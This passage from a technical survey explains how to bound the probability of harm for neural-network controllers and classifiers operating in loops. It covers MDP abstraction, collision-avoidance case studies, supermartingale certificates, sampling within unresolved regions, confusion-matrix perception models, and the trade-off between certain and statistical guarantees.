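The usual way to bound a loop is to turn it into a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finitely many states, and in each state someone picks an option, which fixes the probabilities of the next state. Here the states are cells, and the options in a cell are the decisions that the verifier could not rule out there. An imaginary adversary picks among them so as to make harm as likely as possible. Let A(c) be the set of possible decisions in cell c, and let T(c′ | c, a) be the probability of moving to cell c′ after decision a. The worst-case probability of harm then satisfies

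P(c) = max over a in A(c) of the sum over c′ of T(c′ | c, a) × P(c′),

with P(c) = 1 for every cell that overlaps the harmful states. A verifier starts with zero in all the other cells and applies the equation once for every step of the run.

The result is an upper bound on the probability of harm for every input in the cell, by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the bound is 1 wherever harm is possible. With one more step, each next cell's bound is already at least the true probability for any input in it. The adversary's options include the real classifier's decision, so the maximum over those options is also at least the true probability. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound, provided the verifier also reverses how it treats the harmful cells and the transitions.

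The adversary has more freedom than any real classifier. Suppose the car reads its sensors once, runs the classifier twice on the same readings, and crashes only if the two outputs differ. The real probability of a crash is zero, because the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. In the MDP, however, the adversary can brake on the first call and coast on the second in every unresolved cell, which gives a bound of 0.180 on the 16 × 16 grid.

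Fixing one decision per cell would be unsound, because two inputs in the same cell can get different answers. But the MDP records only the cell, so it cannot distinguish a return to the same input from a visit to another input in the cell, and the adversary can answer the same input differently each time. The adversary's choice may also depend on the number of steps left or the path taken so far. These inconsistent answers probably matter less in a loop with fresh continuous noise at every step, where a run almost never meets exactly the same input twice, than in programs that reuse a reading. A verifier can also rule them out by keeping the condition g ≥ 0 along the path, since g < 0 on the same readings would be a contradiction.

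### Collision avoidance with neural networks

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of such a loop. Its networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. The advisory logic is VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the vertical part of the ACAS X family. The harmful event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time.

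Each network takes four inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time (up to 40 seconds) until they are horizontally close. It has five layers of 25 ReLUs and outputs a score for each of nine advisories. There is a separate network for each previous advisory. Both aircraft accelerate at random once per second, and the pilot responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the opposite direction 20% of the time.

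Katz and colleagues first divide the input space into cells and use ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, to find the set of possible advisories in each. They keep splitting cells with more than one possible advisory until the cells reach a minimum size. Before calling ReluVal, they run the network on the cell's corners. If two corners give different advisories, the cell contains a decision boundary, so they split it without calling ReluVal, and only along the inputs for which neighbouring corners differ. If the corners agree, they still need ReluVal, because the advisory could change inside the cell.

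This corner-informed splitting took 655.6 seconds for the full model. Halving every side of each doubtful cell took 2,500.3 seconds, and Katz and colleagues estimated that a uniform grid of the smallest cells would take 16,000 seconds.

The method then solves the MDP with an adversary that picks the riskiest possible advisory. The same advisory and random acceleration can also lead from one cell to several next cells, and the method assigns all the probability to the riskiest of them. The error in the bound therefore comes from both doubtful decisions and the rounding of the next state to a cell.

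Rounding errors can add up even if every decision is certain. Suppose an aircraft climbs exactly 25 ft per second and the cells are 10 ft high. From the cell between 0 and 10 ft, it reaches some height between 25 and 35 ft, a range that overlaps the 20–30 and 30–40 cells. If lower altitudes are riskier, the method places it in the 20–30 cell. This happens every second, so the aircraft in the model climbs only 20 ft per second and is 200 ft too low after 40 seconds, twice the vertical distance that defines a near collision. With cells 2 ft high, it would be 40 ft too low.

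Katz and colleagues therefore added two rules for splitting cells while solving the MDP. One rule splits a cell if the riskiest and safest of its possible next cells differ too much for some random acceleration. The other splits a cell if its possible advisories differ too much in risk. They tested both rules on a reduced model in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 ft per second. The table gives the highest bound on the probability of a near collision among cells with 40 seconds left.

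| Splitting rules | Threshold | Cells | Time to solve | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive splitting alone | – | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also on spread of next cells | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also on spread of next cells | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also on spread of next cells | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where advisories differ in risk | 0.005 for both | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

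Adaptive splitting alone leaves a vacuous bound. Splitting on the spread of next cells reduces the bound to 0.0305, and the rule for doubtful advisories lowers it by a further 12% but quadruples the time. Doubtful decisions were therefore not the main source of error in this study. Spending all the computation on the decision boundary would still have left the bound at 1.0.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the last rule may have helped so little because the adaptive splitting had already made the cells small along the decision boundaries. The order of the tests also limits the comparison, because nobody measured how much coarse cells along the boundaries would have worsened the bound if the rounding error had been removed first.

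For the full model, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days of computation on nine processor cores. It holds for every starting state in the model with 40 seconds left, so it doesn't depend on how starting states are distributed, but it does depend on the assumed accelerations. The worst case was a cell in which both aircraft descend fast and the other one is about 660 ft below. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from various starting points and found similar patterns with somewhat lower probabilities. They also computed the risk for the large lookup table that the networks replace, and it was slightly lower than the networks' bound. The analysis also revealed an error in how they had generated the networks.

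### Other ways to abstract a controller

A loop can accumulate error without making any discrete decisions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, studied a robot whose network outputs a movement instead of a label. For each pair of cells, a solver that encodes the whole network checks whether any position in one cell leads to the other with probability at least q. If none does, q is an upper bound on the probability of that transition, and a binary search finds a bound close to the smallest valid one.

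Since each upper bound can come from a different position in the cell, the bounds often sum to more than 1. Suppose three next cells have upper bounds of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on the probability of reaching them, and collision risks of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each bound by its cell's risk and adding the results gives 0.86. Sun and colleagues instead assign probability to the riskiest cells first, up to each cell's bound, until the total is 1, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. They also merge pairs of next cells that are far apart, because no single position is likely to lead to both. Even so, the gap between their bound and the collision rate in about 10,000 simulated runs grew with the number of steps. Their network has no decision boundary, so the whole gap comes from treating many positions as one cell.

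Bacci and Parker (2020) study controllers with discrete actions in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The controllers balance a pole, and a fault makes each action happen twice with probability 0.2. Bacci and Parker split every cell into pieces on which the controller takes a single action, and the adversary picks which piece contains the real state. The splitting has to stop at some precision, so a sound version must allow every possible action in the pieces left along the boundary.

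Bacci and Parker make the box that results from a piece and an action a new state of the MDP, instead of rounding the next state to a fixed grid. This avoids the rounding error, but the number of boxes grows as the run gets longer. With two variables, seven steps produced about 160,000 states. The computation took roughly 50 minutes for that problem and 30 minutes for one with four variables. Seven steps was the longest horizon they report.

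Controllers that pick actions at random have no hard decision boundary. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute a range for the probability of each action in a cell and let the adversary pick any probabilities in these ranges. They split a cell until every range is narrower than a threshold. In a cruise-control problem with seven steps and rectangular cells, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 reduced the upper bound on the probability of a crash from 0.17 to 0.040, but increased the running time from 64 to 176 minutes. Octagonal cells, which allow diagonal sides, gave bounds of 0.12 and 0.031 and took slightly less time.

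Bacci and Parker also tried replacing each new region with an older region that contained it, when one existed. For rectangles with a threshold of 0.5, this cut the time from 64 to 29 minutes but raised the bound from 0.17 to 0.62. The ranges for the actions were as narrow as before, so here too it mattered more how states were treated than how decisions were. The paper's formula for turning ranges of scores into ranges of probabilities is not valid as printed. It uses 1 minus a competing action's lowest score where it should use the lowest score itself, which is presumably a misprint.

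### Exact regions for a classifier that perceives

A third approach removes doubtful cells by computing the classifier's regions exactly. In the neuro-symbolic models of *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), two agents with opposite goals share a continuous environment. Each agent has a neural classifier that maps the environment's state to one of finitely many percepts, and the agent's later choices depend on the percept.

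*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) applies the idea to a single agent that cannot see the full state (a partially observable MDP, or POMDP). The method computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value over a partition of the state space into polytopes. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) extend this to games in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, with a pedestrian-vehicle example and a pursuit example. They find the polytopes by computing the preimage of each percept.

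With such a partition, U is zero, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the agent knowing only the percept and not the exact state. Exact preimages are hard to compute for large classifiers, since computing one took more than 50 minutes even for the small parking network.

### Cutting off a loop

The car's trip can last any number of rounds, but a verifier that follows it round by round has to stop at some point. The mass of the runs still going then is the residual mass, and an upper bound has to count all of it as harm. The verifier can reduce the residual mass by following more rounds and the undecided mass by using finer cells. The table shows the upper bound on harm during the trip for various combinations of round count and cell size.

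| Rounds followed | 16 × 16 grid | 256 × 256 grid | Every decision known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.296 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.157 | 0.124 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.103 |

After two rounds, the bound is 0.292 even with perfect knowledge of the classifier, because 21% of the runs are still going. After ten rounds, the residual mass is about 0.001 or less, and only a finer grid can improve the bound. Doubtful inputs also increase the residual mass. On the 16 × 16 grid, the verifier must assume that the car coasts on every doubtful input, so it counts 3.6% of runs as still going after five rounds instead of 2.0%.

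In *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) use residual mass to bound the results of programs with loops and observations. They prove that the bounds converge to the exact answer as one follows more rounds, provided the program ends with probability 1. If a tenth of the runs never ended, the residual mass would stay at 0.1 or more however many rounds one followed.

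Their second method searches for a bound that decreases geometrically from round to round and covers the whole tail of the loop. The method also bounds averages, such as the expected number of rounds, which residual mass alone cannot do because the unfinished runs could last arbitrarily long. However, some programs have no such bound. Their language also allows only whole-number variables, so modeling the car's trip in it requires replacing the readings and the classifier with a biased coin.

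### Certificates that cover every round at once

A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of harm without following the rounds one by one. It is a function V that assigns each state a nonnegative number. V is at least 1 in every harmful state, and from any other state the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* that V(s) is then an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching harm from s. The bound holds because, if each run stops when harm occurs, the expected value of V never rises above V(s). V is at least 1 in every run that has reached harm, so the probability of harm cannot exceed V(s).

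For the car's trip on the 16 × 16 grid, let V be 1 after harm, 0 after a safe stop, and 0.127 while the trip continues. In the worst case, a round ends in harm with probability 0.0613 and leads to another round with probability 0.5133. The expected value of V after one round is then 0.0613 + 0.5133 × 0.127 = 0.1265, which is below 0.127. This proves that the probability of harm is at most 0.127 over any number of rounds, with no residual mass.

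The grid is still needed because a car that always coasts eventually suffers harm with probability 1. Any proof of a bound below 1 therefore has to use the fact that the classifier brakes on some of the readings.

Other programs can be analyzed without partitioning the decisions. Abate and colleagues test a robot that starts at position 10 and moves back by 2 or forward by 1 with equal probability, until it falls below 0 (safe) or passes 100 (harmful). Let φ ≈ 1.618 be the golden ratio and let V(x) = φ^(x − 101). Since 0.5 × φ^(−2) + 0.5 × φ = 1, the expected value of V stays the same after each move. V is 1 at position 101, where the robot causes harm, so the probability of harm is at most V(10) = φ^(−91), or about 10^(−19).

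Now suppose a neural classifier chooses between this move and a safer one, which goes back by 3 or forward by 1. The safer move multiplies the expected value of V by 0.927, so V satisfies the condition for both moves. The same bound therefore holds whatever the classifier decides, and the verifier can ignore the decision boundary. If the classifier could also choose to go back or forward by 1 with equal probability, that move would multiply the expected value of V by 1.118. The verifier would then have to prove that the classifier never chooses it, or find another V.

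Finding a good V is the hard part. Abate and colleagues train a small ReLU network to serve as V on sampled states. A solver then checks the two conditions over all states, and they add any violating state it finds to the training set. For the robot, their networks gave average bounds of 0.027 to 0.029, better than the 0.099 from the best linear function but far above 10^(−19). A certificate does not reveal such a gap, whereas a partition with lower and upper bounds does. Their theorem allows programs with jumps, but none of their test programs contains a neural classifier.

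Related work verifies neural controllers. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) use a neural certificate to prove that a system reaches a goal and avoids danger with at least a chosen probability over unlimited time, and they can also use the certificate to train the controller. Their guarantee applies to Lipschitz continuous systems, and a program that switches between braking and coasting at a boundary is generally not Lipschitz continuous. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) treats systems that evolve in continuous time and checks the certificate with interval bound propagation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and the certificate together for such systems. Its certificate proves success with probability at least 1 − 1/β, where β is a parameter, so a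 guarantee of 0.95 requires β = 20.

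## Inputs too large to partition, and sampling inside the undecided region

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Halving the range of each number once would give about 10^925 boxes. A verifier that stops after a million boxes has made only about 20 cuts to reach a typical box, so more than 3,000 of the numbers still have their full range in that box, and U stays close to 1. Tools that split on neurons can handle pictures, but only by starting from a small region around a single picture.

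When the inputs are too large to partition, engineers usually run the classifier on random inputs and accept a bound that holds with high confidence instead of certainty. When the inputs are few enough to partition, they can partition them first and sample only where the verifier could not decide.

### Sampling only the unresolved cells

Let q be the share of the undecided mass on which the car brakes. Then

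P(brake) = B + U × q.

The verifier computes B and U exactly. A sound bound has to allow every q from 0 to 1, so its interval has width U. To narrow it, we can draw n random inputs from the unresolved cells and run the classifier on each. If sampling shows that q lies between q₁ and q₂, then P(brake) lies between B + U × q₁ and B + U × q₂, an interval of width U × (q₂ − q₁).

Hoeffding's inequality gives such an interval. The observed share differs from q by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For 95% confidence and 10,000 samples, t is 0.0136. On the 16 × 16 grid, U is 0.18, so P(brake) is known to within 0.0136 × 0.18 = 0.0024 and P(harm) to within 0.0002. In a typical run, the car brakes in 3,357 of the 10,000 samples, which puts P(harm) between 0.0557 and 0.0561, compared with the sound interval of [0.0452, 0.0613].

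When the cells are boxes, the engineer can easily draw these samples by picking an unresolved cell with probability proportional to its mass and then a random point inside it. Spreading the same 10,000 samples over the whole square would make the interval for P(brake) 5.6 times as wide, and matching the narrower interval would take 31 times as many samples. Counting harmful runs directly, instead of sampling the decision, would make the interval for P(harm) 11 times as wide, because the count would include the randomness of flip, whose probabilities are already known from the program.

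Proving the limit of 0.06 takes far fewer samples, because it requires showing only that q is at least 0.082, and the true value is 0.336. With 200 samples, the probability that the observed share exceeds q by more than 0.186 is at most one in a million. Subtracting 0.186 from a typical observed share of about 0.336 therefore gives a lower bound on q of about 0.15.

For rare events, the Clopper–Pearson interval is better than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact binomial probabilities of the count, so it narrows when the observed share is near 0 or 1. In the earlier example where the car brakes only in two tiny corners, U was 0.0078 and the upper bound on harm was 78 times the true value of 0.0001. Ten thousand samples from the two corner cells would typically include 128 where the car brakes, giving an interval for P(harm) of about 0.00008 to 0.00012.

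The samples used to estimate q must be fresh. Li and colleagues use random inputs to decide where to cut, so reusing those inputs would bias the estimate. An engineer who checks the interval after every batch also has to divide the allowed 5% failure probability among the checks.

The gain from sampling inside the undecided region shrinks as the number of inputs d grows. Suppose a verifier makes N cell evaluations and N random runs. U shrinks like N^(−1/(d−1)) and the sampling interval like N^(−1/2), so the combined width shrinks like N^(−1/2 − 1/(d−1)). That is N^(−3/4) with five inputs, but with 3,072 inputs it is practically N^(−1/2), the rate of plain sampling.

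### Accepting regions with a stated confidence

ε-ProVe, the sampling tool that took part in the timing comparison with ProbabilityBounds, uses random inputs in place of bound propagation. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe a simple loop. The tool runs the network on n random points in a box. If every margin is at least zero, it accepts the box as safe. If every margin is negative, it marks the box unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box, until the pieces reach a minimum side ε.

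The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks. If more than a share 1 − R of a box is unsafe, n independent random points are all safe with probability below R^n. Marzari and colleagues use R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, which makes this probability about 2.4 × 10^(−8). They conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the volume of each accepted box is unsafe. The method requires independent random points but no knowledge of the network. For non-uniform inputs, one would draw the points from the input distribution within the box, and the 0.5% would refer to probability instead of volume.

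The proof counts only the boxes that the tool returns, which seems too few, because a box that the tool tested and then split could also have passed by chance. The safe count is the total number of tests. Using 3,500 points per test is enough for 99.9% confidence across about 41,000 tests, and a million tests would need only about 4,100 points each.

| Problem | Inputs | Accepted boxes | Accepted share | Reference share | Time |
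|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network 2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small network 2_56 | 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2,1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 26.9 s |

The reference shares for the two small networks come from exact counting, which took more than three hours for each. The shares for the other two come from sampling a million random inputs, which took 0.6 seconds. Sampling without boxes is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants only the probability. The boxes also show where the safe inputs are, which helps an engineer repair the network or restrict where it operates.

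Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of the safe set that the tool finds. If boxes with sides of at least kε can fill the safe set, the tool accepts at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it. With k = 20, this guaranteed share is 81% for two inputs, 10% for 22, and below 10^(−140) for a small colour picture. The theorem also requires R to exceed 1 − ε^d. At R = 99.5% and with five inputs, ε would have to be more than a third of the input range, so k could be at most 2 and the guaranteed share would be zero. So for ACAS Xu and the robot, only the guarantee about accepted boxes is informative, although the tool evidently did well on both.

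The guarantee also allows up to 0.5% of the accepted volume to be unsafe, however long the tool runs. In the car program, this could change P(harm) by at most 0.00045. That would make the guarantee useless for a target of one in ten thousand. Lowering the allowed share to 0.01% takes about 175,000 points per box.

### How much of real image data stays unresolved

For images, verifiers usually report results about a region around each test image, so the size of the region matters as much as the percentage. The CIFAR-10 rows below come from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), in which Alessandro De Palma and others trained networks to be easy to verify. The next two rows repeat results from Wang and Tsiotras and from Björklund and colleagues.

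| Pictures | Region around each test picture | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | every value may move by up to 2 steps out of 255 | 63% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | every value may move by up to 8 steps out of 255 | 35% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | random normal noise; label must survive with probability 0.95 | 57% | 43% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | any colours in a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels; 90% of the preimage | 70% | 30% |

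The last column includes pictures the network misreads as well as pictures the verifier could not certify. Even without any change to the pictures, the CIFAR-10 networks misread about 20% of them at the smaller radius and 47% at the larger one, so nothing can prove those correct. In each case, the network reads another 17% to 18% or so correctly, but the verifier could not certify them. Some of these do have a differently labelled picture within the radius, and the isoperimetric results suggest that there will always be some. The traffic-sign row has a weaker standard, since 90% coverage counts as a proof.

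Larger pictures require a different classifier. Nicholas Carlini and others (2022) certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with pixel values scaled to [0, 1]. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the picture shifts each value by about a third of one step out of 255. Their classifier adds random noise to the picture many times and takes a vote. Because it estimates the vote from samples, its certificates hold with high confidence rather than certainty.

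None of these percentages is U. The regions around 10,000 test pictures contain essentially none of the pictures a camera will take tomorrow, since two photographs of the same street a second apart will usually differ by more than 2 steps somewhere. But if tomorrow's pictures come from the same source as the test set, the test results indicate how often a verifier would fail on a new one. A car could run the verifier on each new picture and hand control to the driver when it cannot prove that the label stays the same throughout the region. The car does not know the true label, so pictures the network misreads may pass this check. On the CIFAR-10 networks at the smaller radius, the car would still hand over for at least about a sixth of the pictures, because the network reads that many correctly but the verifier cannot certify them.

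### Replacing the classifier with a table of its errors

Instead of pixels, a program can sample the true situation, such as "obstacle 30 metres ahead", and then sample the classifier's answer from a table of measured error rates. The program then has no decision boundary, and uncertainty about the rates replaces U. In the car program, flip(p) replaces the test g ≥ 0, where p is the measured braking rate. If the rate is 0.49 over 10,000 recorded readings, p lies between 0.476 and 0.504 with 95% confidence, and P(harm) lies between 0.0547 and 0.0571.

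A table of this kind is a confusion matrix, which machine-learning engineers compute anyway. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) turned one into a Markov chain that existing model checkers could analyse. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It reads colour pictures of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and estimates the aircraft's offset from the line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues rounded the offset to five classes and the heading to three, then counted the network's answers on 11,108 pictures. For the heading they found:

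| True heading | Pictures | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model checker PRISM then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, regardless of the network's size.

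If the aircraft is heading left and the network outputs "right", the controller will usually turn further left, which is a failure in the model. The measured rate of this misclassification in the table is zero, so it never happens in the model. But with no cases in 2,101 pictures, the rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but they left out mistakes that did not appear in the data, and the calculation did not get beyond four steps in two hours.

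They also tested a guard that rejects a picture when its neuron activations match patterns linked to large errors. It let through 82% of the pictures, and on those the accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes a new picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The computed probability of aborting is tiny, but the model treats the pictures as independent, and ten pictures taken in the same fog are probably all bad.

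### Intervals of error rates

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give every entry of the table an interval. In their example, a car must brake for a stationary obstacle, which it detects more reliably as it approaches. They divide the distance into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. To have confidence 1 − α in all |S| intervals together, they allow each a failure probability of α/|S|.

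Such an interval covers only the average detection rate in a bin, but the car may be at the far end of the bin, where the rate is different. So they fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin. In their synthetic test, the rate falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so a bin covering that range needs an extra 0.24 on each side. Ten one-metre bins need only about 0.025 each. But with 1,000 measurements, each small bin has only 100, and the statistical part of the half-width rises from about 0.03 to 0.10. The narrow bins are still better here, though they would not be with much less data.

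The realistic test used 181,000 detections by the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator. The braking system crashed in 330 of 500 runs from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and the model's intervals for the probability of stopping safely contained the measured value at every bin width. A model that used single measured rates instead of intervals was wrong at every bin width, and one that used Clopper–Pearson intervals without widening them was right only for small bins. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. This assumption held up in the simulator but can't be fully checked from data.

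Dependence between pictures is a more basic problem. At each step, these models sample the detector's answer independently, given the true state. If a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of pictures and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. If it instead misses the 10% of obstacles that have an unusual colour, it misses them in all ten pictures, so the probability is 10%. To account for this, the table would need to include colour in the state. Wider intervals for the miss rate would not be enough.

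### When the surroundings change

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two changes that can affect measured error rates. A new driving policy changes how often the car is in each state but not the error rate in each state. Cleaveland and colleagues relied on those rates staying the same when they measured detections at a steady 6 metres per second and predicted crashes at 20. New weather or a new camera changes the error rate in each state, so the measured rates no longer apply. Scarbro and Mangal use intervals partly as a margin against such changes, and their shield blocks any action whose safety is too doubtful under some error rates in the intervals. The sound version of the shield works on small models but not on their largest ones. A sampling-based version takes less computation and scales to larger models, but lacks the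 soundness guarantee.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environment condition. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely it is that the old intervals still hold in a new place. They collect new data there, combine it with a uniform prior to compute a posterior distribution for the error rates, and measure how much of that distribution lies inside the old intervals.

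In the car program, suppose the old interval for the braking rate is [0.476, 0.504], and the car brakes on 480 of 1,000 readings in a new city. The observed rate of 0.48 is close to the old one, but the probability that the true rate in the new city lies in the old interval is only about one half, because 1,000 readings are too few to estimate it precisely enough. A wider interval would make the check easier to pass but would give a weaker bound on harm.

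With many states, Peper and colleagues take the median of these probabilities as the overall confidence, since states with little data would otherwise dominate. The median can be high even if nearly half the states fit badly, and a car can crash in any of them. Even the lowest value, which they call the conservative choice, is too high as a probability that all the states fit. If 100 states each fit independently with probability 0.99, all of them fit with probability only 0.37.

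### Certain bounds or confident ones

Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty in high-risk uses such as medicine and driving. Selection is a strong argument for this preference. A team that tests 100 unsafe networks at 95% confidence can expect up to five to pass, and a team that keeps retraining unsafe networks until one passes will ship one of those. The risk of a false certificate also grows with the number issued. Among 1,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, one may well be false, and nobody would know which. Proofs avoid both problems because an unsafe network can't pass one by chance.

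A proof about a cell depends only on the classifier, so it holds for any distribution of inputs. Suppose fog makes the two sensors read the same value in 5% of cases. On the 16 × 16 grid, the verifier only has to recompute the mass of each cell, and the upper bound on P(harm) rises from 0.0613 to 0.0633 without running the classifier again. An error rate measured before the fog can't be updated this way. An ε-ProVe box has the same problem, because the new inputs could fall in the 0.5% of the box that may be unsafe.

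The argument against also starts from the fog. If nobody knows about the fog, a verifier with a 256 × 256 grid certifies an interval of width 0.001 around 0.0559, which is correct for the program but excludes the true P(harm) on the road, 0.0581. Beyond a 128 × 128 grid, U affects the answer less than the error from the fog does, so the extra certainty is of no use. Researchers who build perception models do not answer Boetius and colleagues directly, but their work supports this argument. Scarbro and Mangal expect that deployment will never match the data exactly, and Peper and colleagues think a guarantee from one environment has little value in another until someone checks it there. If an engineer fits the input distribution to records, the final claim about the road is statistical, however carefully the verifier treats the network.

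Reducing a Hoeffding interval's failure probability from one in 20 to one in a billion makes the interval only 2.4 times as wide. Such a low failure probability reduces the concern about accumulating errors and much of the concern about selection, provided that the samples are independent and the team counts every test it ran.

Certainty about U seems worth the effort when the distribution is exact by construction, as in a simulator that draws its own inputs, or when engineers expect to reuse the proof under other distributions. Both advantages mostly disappear for a camera on a road, because there is no formula for the distribution of pictures and no partition to reuse. Collecting more pictures from the places where the car will drive is then more useful than tightening the bound on the network.
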